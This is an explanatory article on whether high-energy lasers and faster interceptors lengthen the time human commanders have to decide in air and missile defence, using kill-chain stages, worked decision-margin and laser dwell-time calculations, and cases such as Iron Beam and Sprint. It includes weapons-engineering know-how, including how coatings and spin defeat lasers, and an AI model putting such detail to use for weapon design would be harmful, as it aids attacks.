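# Whether lasers and faster interceptors give human decision-makers more time in air and missile defence

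## How an air-defence engagement uses its time

Air and missile defence means protecting ships, bases, cities and troops against aircraft, drones, rockets and missiles. The defender finds an incoming weapon with radar or other sensors, works out what it is, and tries to destroy or disable it before it arrives. Armed forces mostly do this with interceptors, which are guided missiles launched at the threat. Some forces now also have high-energy lasers, which damage the threat with a beam of light.

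When Houthi forces in Yemen attacked shipping in the Red Sea, the crews of American destroyers often had only seconds to decide whether to engage a drone or missile and with which weapon, according to CBS News. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet, told CBS that a missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact and that the destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide, figures repeated by Palestine Chronicle. At least 60 of the 75 seconds are therefore not available for the captain's decision.

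Lasers and faster interceptors might give some of those seconds back. Defense.info's *The Strategic Imperative of Directed Energy in USAF Airpower* (2025), a commentary, argues for directed-energy weapons by citing threats such as hypersonic warheads, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and leave a defender only seconds to decide. A laser beam reaches its target almost at once, and a fast interceptor gets there sooner than a slow one, so a commander could hold fire for longer and still stop the attack. The hope is that people would use the extra time to make better decisions about what to shoot at. Testing this requires knowing how an engagement uses its time.

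### From detection to kill assessment

The engagement timeline is the sequence from detecting a threat to confirming that the defence has stopped it. Military writers also call it a kill chain, because an interruption at any stage can break the whole process, as *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* explains. In *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), Bath, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the naval version step by step. The laboratory helps the US Navy design its ships' combat systems, and the Navy's land-based Aegis Ashore sites use the same kinds of components.

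An engagement starts with detection. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close, however fast the ship's own weapons are. For a sea-skimmer, a missile that flies just above the waves, *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) puts the effective horizon at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km).

A single radar echo is of little use, so the combat system links successive measurements into a track. Bath defines a track as all the information the system holds on one object: its position, velocity, class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris and so on), type and, where applicable, whether it is friend or foe. Rotating radars take several seconds between measurements of the same object, and a fast missile travels a good distance in that time. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne expected improved radars to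 cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Aiming most weapons requires a better track, which Bath calls fire-control-quality. To produce one, the radar must measure the target more often or in a different way, or a second sensor must contribute measurements.

Meanwhile, the defender has to identify the object. It may be a missile on its way to the ship, an airliner or harmless debris, and near a busy coast there are many candidates. Bath notes that the track becomes more accurate and the target's identity more certain as the target comes closer, because the sensors keep adding measurements. Waiting therefore usually gives the defender more information but less time to act on it.

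The next step is the engagement decision. Bath describes it as comparing the track with operational doctrine, the rules that officers have set for the situation, and then choosing among the weapons that could work, given how many remain and how effective each is likely to be. Frank Peterkin, then the Pentagon's principal director for directed energy, called this early part of the chain "one of the biggest challenges" in bringing lasers into service. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s directed energy guru sees ‘uncomfortable choices’ ahead for military commanders*, he listed questions including what the target is, where it is going, when it will get there and whether a laser would work against it.

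The next steps depend on the weapon. An interceptor is a rocket with a guidance system and, usually, an explosive warhead. Before launch, the combat system has to give it a common clock and a common set of coordinates. After the motor ignites, the ship may send corrections by radio. Near the end of the flight, the missile's own seeker finds the target and guides the missile to it. An interceptor's flyout time is the time it needs to fly from its launcher to the target. The target keeps moving during that time, so the combat system has to aim for a predicted meeting point, and the longer the flight, the further ahead it has to predict.

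A high-energy laser is a directed-energy weapon, which the Pentagon defines as a weapon that uses concentrated electromagnetic energy, rather than kinetic energy, to damage or disable (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The laser heats one spot on the target, which might be several inches across according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026). Light covers 25 km in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so nobody has to calculate an intercept course. But the beam must stay on the same spot until enough heat has built up to disable the target, and *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons* compares it to a blowtorch for this reason. The time this takes is called the dwell time. According to the Congressional Research Service, it lasts seconds, and redirecting the beam to the next target takes several more, though the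 dwell time varies with the beam's power, the distance, the weather and the target's material.

The last step is kill assessment, which means checking whether a shot has disabled its target. If the threat is still far enough away, the defender can look at the result before deciding whether to fire again. Atkinson and Kress call this tactic shoot-look-shoot in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*.

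### The decision margin

A few more terms turn this sequence into arithmetic. The keep-out range is the distance from the defended place by which the defence must have stopped the threat. It is greater than zero because a missile that breaks up close by can still do harm: Ousborne warned that slow interceptors would meet their targets so near the ship that debris might strike it. The latest firing time is the last moment at which someone can order a shot and still stop the threat at the keep-out range. The decision margin is the time between having a usable, identified track and the latest firing time:

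decision margin = (detection range − keep-out range) / threat speed − time to track and identify − launch delay − flyout or dwell time

The fraction is the time the threat takes to fly from the point of detection to the keep-out range, and the other terms are subtracted from it. The formula assumes that the threat flies straight at the defended place at constant speed. It also allows time for only one shot, with none for kill assessment and a second attempt.

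This example uses round numbers that don't describe any particular weapon. A cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead, approaches at 250 m/s, somewhat below the speed of sound. The defender's radar detects it at 25 km. The interceptor takes 3 s to launch and averages 700 m/s. It cannot intercept anything closer than 2 km, so that is the keep-out range.

The cruise missile takes (25,000 − 2,000) / 250 = 92 s to reach the 2 km line. The interceptor takes 3 s to launch and then 2,000 / 700, or about 2.9 s, to reach the same line. The latest firing time is therefore 92 − 3 − 2.9, or about 86 s after detection. If tracking and identification take 15 s, about 71 s remain.

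| Time after detection | Event | Distance of the cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Radar detects the cruise missile | 25 km |
| 15 s | Identified track is ready; decision margin begins | 21.3 km |
| 86 s | Latest firing time; decision margin ends | 3.5 km |
| 89 s | Interceptor leaves the launcher | 2.7 km |
| 92 s | Interception at the keep-out range | 2 km |

This sum uses the flyout time of the last possible shot, which travels only 2 km. If the commander gave the order as soon as the track was ready, the interceptor would fly for about 22 s and meet the cruise missile 15 km out.

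A faster and lower threat leaves far less than 71 s. Prengaman and colleagues considered a supersonic sea-skimmer that flies at half a nautical mile per second, about 930 m/s, and reaches the ship 20 s after crossing the horizon. They estimated that a manual decision typically takes 15 s and concluded that a process involving a person could not work in this case. With the illustrative interceptor, which has a 3 s launch delay and a 2 km limit, the defender must fire within about 12 s of the missile crossing the horizon. If tracking and identification again take 15 s, the decision margin is minus 3 s, so the last moment to fire passes before the defender has an identified track. Cooper's figure of 9 to 15 s for a captain in the Red Sea lies between the two cases.

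### In the loop and on the loop

Either a person or software can use the decision margin, depending on how officers set up the weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless the person watching it steps in. If the person takes longer than the margin allows, the threat gets through when a human is in the loop, and the weapon fires at something nobody has checked when a human is on the loop.

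The meaning of "on the loop" varies somewhat. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use it for a person who controls only the planning of the automation, which is less than the power to stop it. They also distinguish "management by consent", where the operator must take an active part in the decision, from "management by exception", where the operator only reacts. They prefer management by consent, except when almost no time remains.

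Crews can move from one arrangement to the other within a single attack. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which connects the sensors and weapons of aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it recommends an engagement to the operator, and an automatic mode, in which it orders the engagement itself. Officers choose between them beforehand, in "doctrine statements" that they assign to sectors around the ship. Under a sample statement published by Prengaman and colleagues, the system may automatically fire two missiles at a track of unknown identity if it flies at 500 knots or more and meets the other criteria, but it needs an operator to launch decoys. The designers required stronger evidence for automatic fire. They set the tolerable rate of false launches of self-defence missiles in normal automatic operation at one-hundredth of the rate for false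 recommendations to the operator, which is classified.

*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) retells a fictional night attack from a Navy planning document. Earlier in the evening, the officers on a group of amphibious ships enter their doctrine, and so make part of the decision to fire before any target appears. An aircraft then leaves the civilian traffic and launches missiles at the ships. The officers evaluate the targets, engage in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship outside the group's data link survives because its system automatically shoots down a missile that the other defences missed.

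### Five premises

The claim that lasers and faster interceptors give people more time can be divided into five premises. All five must be true for the new weapon to lead to a better human decision.

1. The new weapon takes less time from firing to kill. For an interceptor that time is the launch delay plus the flyout time, about 6 s for the last possible shot in the example. For a laser it is the time to aim plus the dwell time.

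2. The latest firing time therefore moves later. If the threat, the detection range and the keep-out range stay the same, each second saved between the order and the kill adds a second to the decision margin.

3. The seconds gained go to the engagement decision and not to another use. A commander might instead fire just as early as before and keep the time for kill assessment and a second shot.

4. Designers, commanders and rules let a person use them. The relevant choices include the mode in which a crew runs its weapons, the doctrine its officers have entered, and policies such as the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

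5. The person decides better for having them. Better here means fewer shots at airliners, friendly aircraft and false tracks, without more real threats getting through. The extra seconds might help because the sensors deliver more measurements in them, or because the person has longer to think about the measurements already on the screen.

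## How long a laser must hold its beam on a target

The first premise is that the new weapon takes less time from firing to kill. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, but this shortens the time less than one might expect because the beam does almost no damage on arrival. The part of the target under the beam first has to melt, catch fire or become too weak to bear its load. The laser has to follow the target for as long as this heating takes, whereas ordinary ammunition releases its energy on impact with no noticeable delay (Stupl and Neuneck 2010, *Assessment of Long Range Laser Weapon Engagements*).

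Published rules of thumb put the dwell time at several seconds, though it varies so much that a single figure is of limited use. *Counter-Directed Energy Weapons*, a Mobility Engineering article on protecting naval drones against lasers, gives five to ten seconds for a hard kill, which means destroying or crippling the target rather than just blinding its sensors. *Feasibility of High Energy Lasers for Interdiction Activities* (Romero Chero, 2017), a thesis on stopping drug smugglers' boats, allows up to about ten seconds.

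### The dwell-time formula

A rough estimate needs only four quantities:

dwell time ≈ (energy per area needed × spot area) / (beam power × share that gets through the air)

The time a laser must hold its beam on a target is the energy that the whole spot must receive before the target fails, divided by the power that arrives there. A power of 100 kW delivers 100 kJ every second.

Suppose a 100 kW laser fires at a target whose skin fails once each square centimetre has received 3 kJ. At a distance of 5 km, the spot is 10 cm across and 70% of the beam gets through the air. At 10 km, the spot is 20 cm across and 40% gets through.

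| | Target at 5 km | Target at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Spot area | 79 cm² | 314 cm² |
| Energy the spot must receive | 236 kJ | 942 kJ |
| Power that arrives | 70 kW | 40 kW |
| Dwell time | 3.4 s | 24 s |

Doubling the distance from 5 km to 10 km makes the dwell time seven times as long, mostly because the beam's spot on the target has four times the area and so spreads the same power more thinly.

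### What it takes to break the target

Experiments suggest that the assumed figure of 3 kJ/cm² is reasonable. In *Lethality Effects of a High-Power Solid-State Laser*, Boley, Fochs and Rubenchik (2007) report firing a 25 kW laser at slabs of iron and aluminium 1 cm thick at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, while blowing air across them at about 100 m/s to imitate flight. An aluminium slab with dull grey paint, exposed to 2.8 kW/cm², melted through shortly after 2 s, after receiving about 6 kJ/cm². If the energy needed is proportional to thickness, 3 kJ/cm² would melt through painted aluminium about 5 mm thick, and a thinner skin would need less. For aluminium 1 cm thick, the dwell times in the table would double to about 7 s and 47 s.

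Bare metal is harder to melt because it reflects most of the light. Without paint, the aluminium melted through after about 3 s at 6.2 kW/cm², a total of about 19 kJ/cm². When Boley and colleagues used roughly half that intensity for 5 s, the slab received nearly as much energy, 16 kJ/cm², but reached only about 400 °C and did not melt. Aluminium conducts heat so well that much of the energy had time to spread sideways.

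The energy needed per unit area is therefore not really constant, and treating it as constant tends to make a weak beam look more effective than it is. In the 10 km example, the target receives only 0.13 kW/cm², about a twentieth of what the painted slab received. But a spot 20 cm across loses a smaller share of its heat through its edges than the 3 cm spots at Livermore did, so the 24 s could be too short or too long.

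Iron melted through within the 5 s of firing when air flowed over it, but not when nitrogen did. The experimenters concluded that the hot iron was burning in the air, which added about 35% to the energy from the laser.

An attacker can exploit these differences. Stupl and Neuneck modelled the Airborne Laser, an American project to shoot down ballistic missiles from a Boeing 747 while their engines were still burning. They calculated that stripping the paint from an aluminium missile and polishing the surface could cut the share of light it absorbs from 10% to 4%, enough to prevent significant heating in their example. Polished aluminium soon tarnishes, so they thought it would be more practical to polish the missile at the last minute or give it a thin gold coating. The Congressional Research Service also lists shielding and ablative coatings, which wear away and take heat with them, as countermeasures,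 though such measures can make a weapon heavier or more expensive.

Rotation also helps the attacker, because it moves the heated patch out of the beam. A cylinder 20 cm across is 63 cm around, so if it spins several times during the dwell, a 10 cm spot heats each point along the middle of its track for only about a sixth of the time. The dwell needed at 5 km then rises from 3.4 s to about 21 s. In Stupl and Neuneck's model, even one turn about every three seconds greatly reduced the heating.

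A laser can make a missile's skin fail without melting it, because metal loses strength well before it melts and the skin has to bear the load of the missile's acceleration. Stupl and Neuneck calculated that even with an assumed power of 3 MW, the Airborne Laser could put no more than about 0.3 kW/cm² on a missile flying from North Korea towards Japan. The skin would not reach its melting point, but it could become weak enough to buckle or tear. In their calculation the load exceeded the skin's elastic limit 47 s or 68 s after launch, depending on how well the optics corrected for turbulence, and in both cases before the engine burned out at 70 s. They left out cooling by the fuel behind the skin, which would delay the failure.

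A drone or rocket may also have parts that fail under a laser's heat much sooner than its body. In Business Standard's *A laser dome*, Rajan Kochhar, a retired Indian general, names the motor, the fuel system and the control surfaces as weak parts. Heating a weak part lowers the energy needed, so how long the beam must stay on the target depends partly on where the crew aims.

### What the optics and the air do to the beam

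Even a perfect laser beam spreads with distance because of diffraction. The smallest possible spot has a diameter of roughly 2.44 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter. High-energy solid-state lasers typically use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1 µm. The test telescope in the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* is 30 cm across. With a mirror that size, the smallest spot is about 4 cm across at 5 km and 8 cm at 10 km. The spots in the worked examples are about two and a half times as wide, which allows for two other effects.

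Jitter is the slight shaking of the beam as the mount vibrates or the tracking lags. An error of ten millionths of a radian, about two seconds of arc, moves the spot by 5 cm at a range of 5 km and by 10 cm at 10 km. This movement spreads the beam's energy over a larger area.

The other is turbulence. Warmer and cooler pockets of air bend the light by slightly different amounts, so the beam widens and wanders. Engineers describe the severity with the Fried parameter r₀, the width over which the light waves stay in step with each other. Romero Chero gives this approximation for turbulence that is constant along the beam:

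r₀ ≈ 0.33 λ^(6/5) / (R^(3/5) × (Cₙ²)^(3/5))

Here λ is the wavelength, R is the distance to the target and Cₙ² measures the strength of the turbulence. Typical values of Cₙ² run from about 10⁻¹⁷ m^(−2/3) in weak turbulence to 10⁻¹³ in strong turbulence. The beam spreads badly once r₀ is smaller than the laser's mirror. At 5 km, with a wavelength of 1 µm, the formula gives an r₀ of about 2 m in weak turbulence and less than 1 cm in strong turbulence. A laser with a 30 cm mirror could therefore produce anything from a nearly perfect spot to a very poor one, depending on the turbulence. Adaptive optics, which continuously reshape the beam to counteract the distortion, recover part of the loss. Turbulence near the surface tends to weaken with height, so the beam usually spreads more on a shot along the ground or the sea than on a shot upwards.

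The air takes power out of the beam as well as spreading it. Gas molecules and aerosols, which are fine particles such as dust, smoke and salt, absorb some of the light and scatter some of it out of the beam's path. The share that gets through falls exponentially with distance:

share that gets through = e^(−ε × distance)

The extinction coefficient ε is the sum of absorption and scattering by molecules and aerosols. Air that lets 70% of the beam through over 5 km lets 49% through over 10 km. The worked example uses 40% for 10 km, which assumes slightly hazier air than at 5 km. At 49%, the dwell time would be 19 s instead of 24 s. Designers choose wavelengths that water vapour absorbs only weakly, such as 1 µm, but clear air still weakens the beam over distance, according to *Light speed weapons?*, a paper from the Australian defence think tank ASPI. The Congressional Research Service says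 lasers might not work at all in rain or fog.

Absorbed light also causes thermal blooming. The beam heats the air it passes through, and the heated air becomes less dense and acts as a lens that spreads the beam. Wind across the beam helps by carrying the heated air away, as MZA's *System Performance Fundamentals* explains. A target crossing in front of the laser also helps, because the beam moves into fresh air as it follows the target.

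When a missile flies straight at the laser, the beam keeps pointing in the same direction and heating the same column of air. This shot matters most to a ship defending itself, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most laser tests have used crossing targets. It suggests that interceptors or guns might suit head-on shots better.

Blooming also limits the benefit of a more powerful laser. Under the formula, doubling the power halves the dwell time, but a stronger beam also heats the air more, which makes the beam spread more. Mark Gunzinger of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, says in CSBA's *Army Boosting Laser Weapons Power Tenfold* that some people regard 300 kW as an important threshold for some types of cruise missile when the laser has to hit them head-on.

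### The claim for Iron Beam

Iron Beam is a laser that the Israeli company Rafael developed to counter rockets, mortar shells and drones. It is designed to neutralise a target within four to five seconds of locking on, at ranges up to 10 km, according to *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026). Business Standard gives its power as 100 kW, the same as in the worked examples.

At 5 km the claim fits the arithmetic, with a second or so to spare. At 10 km it requires much more favourable conditions than those in the table:

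- **A weaker target.** With a 20 cm spot and 40% of the beam getting through, 5 s of firing delivers about 0.6 kJ/cm². The target would have to fail at a fifth of the assumed energy.
- **A tighter beam.** If the target needs the full 3 kJ/cm² and 40% still gets through, the spot can be at most about 9 cm across. That is close to the 8 cm limit for a 30 cm mirror, so jitter, turbulence and blooming could add almost nothing. A larger mirror would leave more room.
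- **Clearer air alone would not be enough.** If the air took no power out of the beam at all, a 20 cm spot would still need 9.4 s.

A thin-skinned drone crossing in front of the laser on a calm, clear day might meet these conditions, especially if the beam hits a vulnerable part. A kill in 4 to 5 s at 10 km is hard to believe for a spinning rocket or a missile coming head-on in haze. The claim could also be more modest, if 4 to 5 s is the time for a typical kill and 10 km is the range of the furthest one. Business Standard says the 10 km range depends on the target and the atmosphere, and neither article reports a measured dwell time at a stated distance.

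Other figures for lasers suggest shorter distances. ASPI cites Apollo, an Australian laser designed to destroy targets at up to 3 km and blind optical sensors at up to 15 km. Gunzinger likewise expected ground-based lasers of about 100 kW to burn through drones and rockets only at short ranges. These figures don't rule out the claim. Boley and colleagues cite projections that lasers near 100 kW would be effective against mortar shells and Katyusha rockets, two of the threats Iron Beam was designed for.

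The clock in Greenberg's figure starts at lock-on. A crew has a good deal to do before then.

### Finding the aimpoint and staying on it

The US Naval Postgraduate School, which studies laser weapons, describes how one shoots at a drone. Radar detects the drone and sends its position to the laser. This position is too rough for the laser's telescope, which magnifies strongly but covers only a tiny patch of sky, so the operator first finds the drone with a wide-view infrared sensor. The telescope then takes over, and fast-moving mirrors keep the drone in view.

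The operator now has to decide where to aim the beam. Each type of drone has its own vulnerable places, or aimpoints, so the operator identifies the type by comparing the image on the screen with reference pictures. To find an aimpoint on the image, the operator also needs to know the drone's pose, which is the direction it is facing relative to the laser. The pose can be hard to determine because a distant drone appears in infrared as a flat silhouette, with the same outline whether it is flying straight towards the laser or straight away. Radar can resolve this by measuring whether the distance is growing or shrinking. Distance and disturbed air also blur the picture, so the crew may need longer to choose an aimpoint when the laser also needs a longer dwell.

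Once the beam is on, the operator has to keep it on the same spot while the drone moves, turns and shakes, which the School calls aimpoint maintenance. On USS Ponce, which carried a 30 kW laser from 2014 to 2017, a sailor aimed with a handheld controller. If the beam slides along the wing, each place it touches warms a little and then cools, so seconds of firing count only if the beam stays on the same place. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021) treats dwell time as a random quantity, because the beam may have been on the target for the whole time since detection or only part of it. The School's researchers are training software to identify the drone, choose the aimpoint and hold it there.

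What a laser adds to the decision margin depends largely on how much of this work comes after the order to fire. The table below compares the last possible shots of the 100 kW laser and the interceptor from the earlier example. It assumes that the width of the laser's spot is proportional to distance, and that at 2 km the spot is 4 cm wide and about 87% of the beam gets through.

| Keep-out range | Interceptor: launch delay and flyout | Laser: dwell time only |
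|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 5.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 5 km | 10.1 s | 3.4 s |
| 10 km | 17.3 s | 24 s |

At 2 km the laser adds at most 5.5 s to a margin that was already about 71 s against the subsonic cruise missile. It saves that much only if the crew has locked on and chosen an aimpoint before the order comes. If they still have to turn the laser towards the target and find the aimpoint, which could easily take several seconds, most or all of the saving disappears. Blooming would also lengthen the dwell, because the cruise missile is flying straight at the defender. At 5 km the possible saving is 6.7 s.

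At 10 km the laser takes longer than the interceptor to stop a target, even without counting the time needed to aim it. The table understates this disadvantage, because a cruise missile flying at 250 m/s covers about 6 km in 24 s. To stop the missile at 10 km, the crew would have to start firing when it was at least 16 km away, where the beam is even weaker.

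## How much time a faster interceptor saves

A faster interceptor still has to fly to its target, so the time it saves depends on how far it flies. If the launch delay stays the same:

time saved = distance to the interception × (1 / old speed − 1 / new speed)

The speeds are averages over the whole flight. Doubling the speed halves the flyout time, and doubling it again saves only half as much time as the first doubling.

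| Distance to the interception | Saved by going from 700 to 1,400 m/s | Saved by going from 1,400 to 2,800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1.4 s | 0.7 s |
| 5 km | 3.6 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 km | 7.1 s | 3.6 s |

A faster interceptor saves the least time on the latest shot that can still work, because that shot has the shortest distance to fly. In the subsonic cruise missile example, with a keep-out range of 2 km, doubling the interceptor's speed adds 1.4 s to a decision margin of about 71 s. An interceptor that arrived instantly would add only 2.9 s.

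Speed matters more when the defence has to stop the threat further out. If the keep-out range is 10 km, the slower interceptor leaves a margin of about 28 s and the faster one about 35 s, a quarter more. Over 100 km, raising the interceptor's speed from 1,500 to 3,000 m/s saves 33 s. These are round numbers too, since armed forces rarely publish how long their interceptors take to cover a given distance.

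Doubling the interceptor's speed doesn't give the defender enough time to stop the supersonic sea-skimmer at the 2 km line. The missile reaches that line 17.7 s after it crosses the horizon. The faster interceptor moves the latest firing time from 11.9 s to 13.3 s after the crossing, but the identified track is ready only at 15 s. Even with no flyout time, the 3 s launch delay would put the latest firing time at 14.7 s, before the track is ready. Cutting the launch delay from 3 s to 1 s would save 2 s at any distance, compared with the 1.4 s that doubling the speed saves at 2 km.

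Short flights also make a high average speed hard to reach, because a missile starts from rest. If it accelerates steadily all the way:

flyout time = √(2 × distance / acceleration)

A missile needs four times the acceleration to halve its flyout time. At 25 g, or 25 times the acceleration of gravity, it takes about 4 s to fly 2 km, and at 100 g it takes about 2 s. Averaging 700 m/s over the same distance requires about 50 g, and averaging 1,400 m/s requires about 200 g, so the example favours the interceptor at close range.

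### Where a laser is quicker

Suppose a laser needs 5 s of dwell at every distance. It is quicker than a missile only if the missile's launch and flight take longer than 5 s. The distance at which the two take equally long is:

break-even range = missile speed × (dwell time − launch delay)

| | Missile at 700 m/s | Missile at 1,400 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No launch delay | 3.5 km | 7 km |
| 3 s launch delay | 1.4 km | 2.8 km |

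The laser is quicker only beyond these distances. For a last shot at 2 km, including the launch delay, the laser saves 0.9 s compared with the slower missile but loses 0.6 s compared with the faster one.

However, assuming a constant dwell time makes the laser look faster at long range than it is, because the dwell lengthens with distance. The 100 kW laser in the earlier worked examples needs 0.4 s at 2 km but 24 s at 10 km. If it is already aimed, it is quicker than the slower missile out to about 9 km and quicker than the faster one out to about 7 km. Beyond those distances each missile is quicker than the laser, which is the reverse of the result for a constant 5 s dwell.

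If the crew needs 5 s after the order to fire to turn the laser and choose an aimpoint, the laser never beats the faster missile. It beats the slower one only between about 1.6 and 7 km, and by less than 2 s. The Congressional Research Service expects the Navy's shipboard lasers to work at about one mile (1.6 km) and perhaps eventually a few miles, so their useful range falls largely within this band. A difference of a second or two in either direction is smaller than the uncertainty in the dwell time.

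### Speed can buy distance instead

A commander with a faster interceptor can intercept the cruise missile sooner and farther away instead of waiting longer to fire. Suppose the 250 m/s cruise missile is 20 km away when the commander fires, ignoring the launch delay. The interceptor and the missile approach each other at the sum of their speeds, so the slower interceptor, at 700 m/s, meets the missile after 20,000 / (700 + 250), or about 21 s, at a distance of 14.7 km. The faster one meets it after 12 s, at 17.0 km.

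The commander could instead wait 10.5 s before launching the faster interceptor and still stop the cruise missile at 14.7 km. Waiting only 5 s would intercept it at 15.9 km, so each second of waiting reduces the extra distance.

The same switch to a faster interceptor gains 10.5 s here, but only 1.4 s for a last shot at 2 km. The time gained therefore depends on how close the commander is willing to let the threat come. A commander who insists on stopping it far out gains the most time, but has less to begin with.

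### The hypervelocity projectile

A gun avoids a missile's slow start because a shell is fastest when it leaves the barrel. In 2005 the US Navy began developing a railgun, which used electric current instead of gunpowder to fire a guided projectile. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021) gives the projectile's launch speed as 4,500 to 5,600 miles per hour, or about 2,000 to 2,500 m/s. The Navy then realised that ordinary guns could fire the same hypervelocity projectile at a lower speed. Fired from the 5-inch gun on the Navy's destroyers, it reportedly reaches about three times the speed of sound (Mach 3), more than twice the speed of a normal shell.

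In 2012 the Navy listed "decreased time-to-target" among the projectile's advantages. At Mach 3, or about 1,000 m/s, it would cover 2 km in 2 s, compared with 2.9 s for the slower interceptor in the example, and 10 km in about 10 s instead of 14 s. Fired from the railgun, it would cover 10 km in 4 to 5 s. The real times would be longer because the projectile has no motor and air resistance slows it throughout its flight.

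In September 2020 an Army 155 mm howitzer at White Sands in New Mexico reportedly shot down a cruise-missile target with the projectile, the first such interception. The Navy nevertheless asked for no further money for the railgun or the projectile in its fiscal year 2022 budget. In its statement on the railgun, the Navy cited tight budgets, difficulty connecting the gun to ships' combat systems, and the promise of other weapons.

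The Army has since taken up the projectile. In December 2024 it announced plans to have BAE Systems, which developed the projectile, build a mobile 155 mm air-defence cannon, The War Zone's *Railgun Ammo-Firing 155mm Air Defense Cannon Set To Be Awarded To BAE* reports. A full battery would have eight cannons, four radars, two battle managers and at least 144 projectiles. The Army wanted a complete prototype battery in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027 (July to September 2027) and a demonstration the year after. DefenseScoop's *Army to sole-source deal for hypervelocity projectiles, drone-killing artillery cannon* puts planned spending at about $646 million over fiscal years 2025 to 2027.

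BAE has shown a physical prototype of the cannon at a conference in the United States, according to *The US Unveils New 155mm MDACS Self-Propelled Gun* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Defence Industry Europe's *BAE Systems presents 155 mm MDACS artillery system for air defense* gives it a range of up to 80 km and a rate of fire of up to eight projectiles a minute. At that rate, one gun would need 7.5 s between shots, which is several times longer than the time the projectile's speed saves at close range. Eight guns together would fire 144 projectiles in a little over two minutes.

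The Army seems mainly interested in firing many low-cost projectiles. The War Zone describes requirements that include a high rate of fire, a large supply of ammunition and quick reloading. It cites past estimates of $100,000 or less per projectile, compared with about $400,000 for a shoulder-fired Stinger missile and millions for the most advanced interceptor of the Patriot air-defence system. Nothing in its account suggests that the Army wants a fast projectile in order to give officers more time to think.

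### Interceptors against hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider is a warhead that glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere after a rocket has brought it up to speed. In 2024 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly develop the Glide Phase Interceptor, a missile meant to hit a glider before it begins its final dive.

A glider flies much lower than a ballistic warhead for most of its journey, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars for longer. A radar can detect a glider at a height of 40 km from about 800 km away, and a ballistic warhead at a height of 400 km from about 2,600 km away. To detect gliders earlier, the Pentagon planned two kinds of satellite, which the Congressional Research Service described while Congress was considering the fiscal year 2022 budget. Satellites with a wide field of view would find the glider and direct more sensitive satellites towards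 it, which could then provide data good enough to aim a ground-based interceptor.

Earlier detection can add more to the decision margin than a faster interceptor does. Against a glider travelling at 2 km/s, each additional 100 km of detection range adds 50 s. Doubling the interceptor's speed from 1.5 to 3 km/s adds 33 s for an interception 100 km away, and less for a closer one.

A faster interceptor also helps against a target that can turn. A glider that accelerates sideways at 1 g is about 22 km from its predicted path after 67 s, the time the slower interceptor needs to fly 100 km. After 33 s, when the faster one arrives, the glider is about 5 km from that path. The error grows with the square of the flyout time, so halving the flyout time cuts the error the interceptor must correct to a quarter. But this benefit is largest when the commander fires the faster interceptor at once. Holding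 fire also lets the sensors follow any turns the glider makes in the meantime, though it brings the interception closer to the defended place.

### Sprint

Sprint was a nuclear-armed American missile whose designers did want speed so that it could be fired later. It was the last line of defence against Soviet intercontinental missiles, first in the Nike-X plans and then in Safeguard, the system the Army built in North Dakota. Bell Laboratories, which led the development, explains the reasoning in its history of the programme, in *Chapter 9. SPRINT MISSILE SUBSYSTEM*. An attacking missile could release decoys and debris along with its warheads. In space a light decoy travels like a heavy warhead, but in the atmosphere drag slows light objects more. If Sprint's reaction time was short enough, defenders could wait for the atmosphere to separate the decoys from the warheads before firing.

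Martin Marietta began work on the missile in 1963 and first flew it in November 1965. It was a cone 8 m long and weighed about 3.4 tonnes. A gas-driven piston ejected it from its underground launcher, and the first motor ignited as the missile left the launcher. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* gives the expected acceleration loads as 100 g.

A typical Sprint interception, according to *Chapter 2. NIKE-X SYSTEM*, took place 40,000 feet (12 km) up and 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away, after about 10 s of flight. That is 22 km in a straight line, at an average of about 2.2 km/s. Zeus, the longer-range missile in the same plans, took about 300 s to cover nearly 600 km in a typical interception, an average of roughly 2 km/s. Sprint was therefore only slightly faster on average, but it reached such a speed almost immediately, which a missile must do to save time over a short distance.

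A rough calculation shows how long Sprint's speed let the defence wait before launching. A warhead enters the atmosphere at more than 6 km/s, so it would travel about 60 km during Sprint's 10 s flight if it didn't slow down. On a path descending at 30 degrees, it would be about 42 km up when Sprint launched, low enough for drag to have slowed very light objects. An interceptor averaging 700 m/s would need 32 s to reach the same meeting point. The defence would have to launch it while the warhead was more than 100 km up, where there is almost no air to separate light objects from the warhead.

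Waiting could not filter out every decoy. The Nike-X planners expected the Soviet Union to build some decoys that imitated a warhead's weight-to-drag ratio and radar echo down to such a low altitude that the defence might have to shoot at them anyway.

Computers would have made more use of the wait than people. In the Nike-X design, radars followed the objects as they separated, programs estimated the objects' weights from the radar signals, and the system launched Sprints as it identified threats. Stored programs controlled every phase from surveillance to missile guidance. Once a person had released the missiles, the human role was to add to or change the system's responses.

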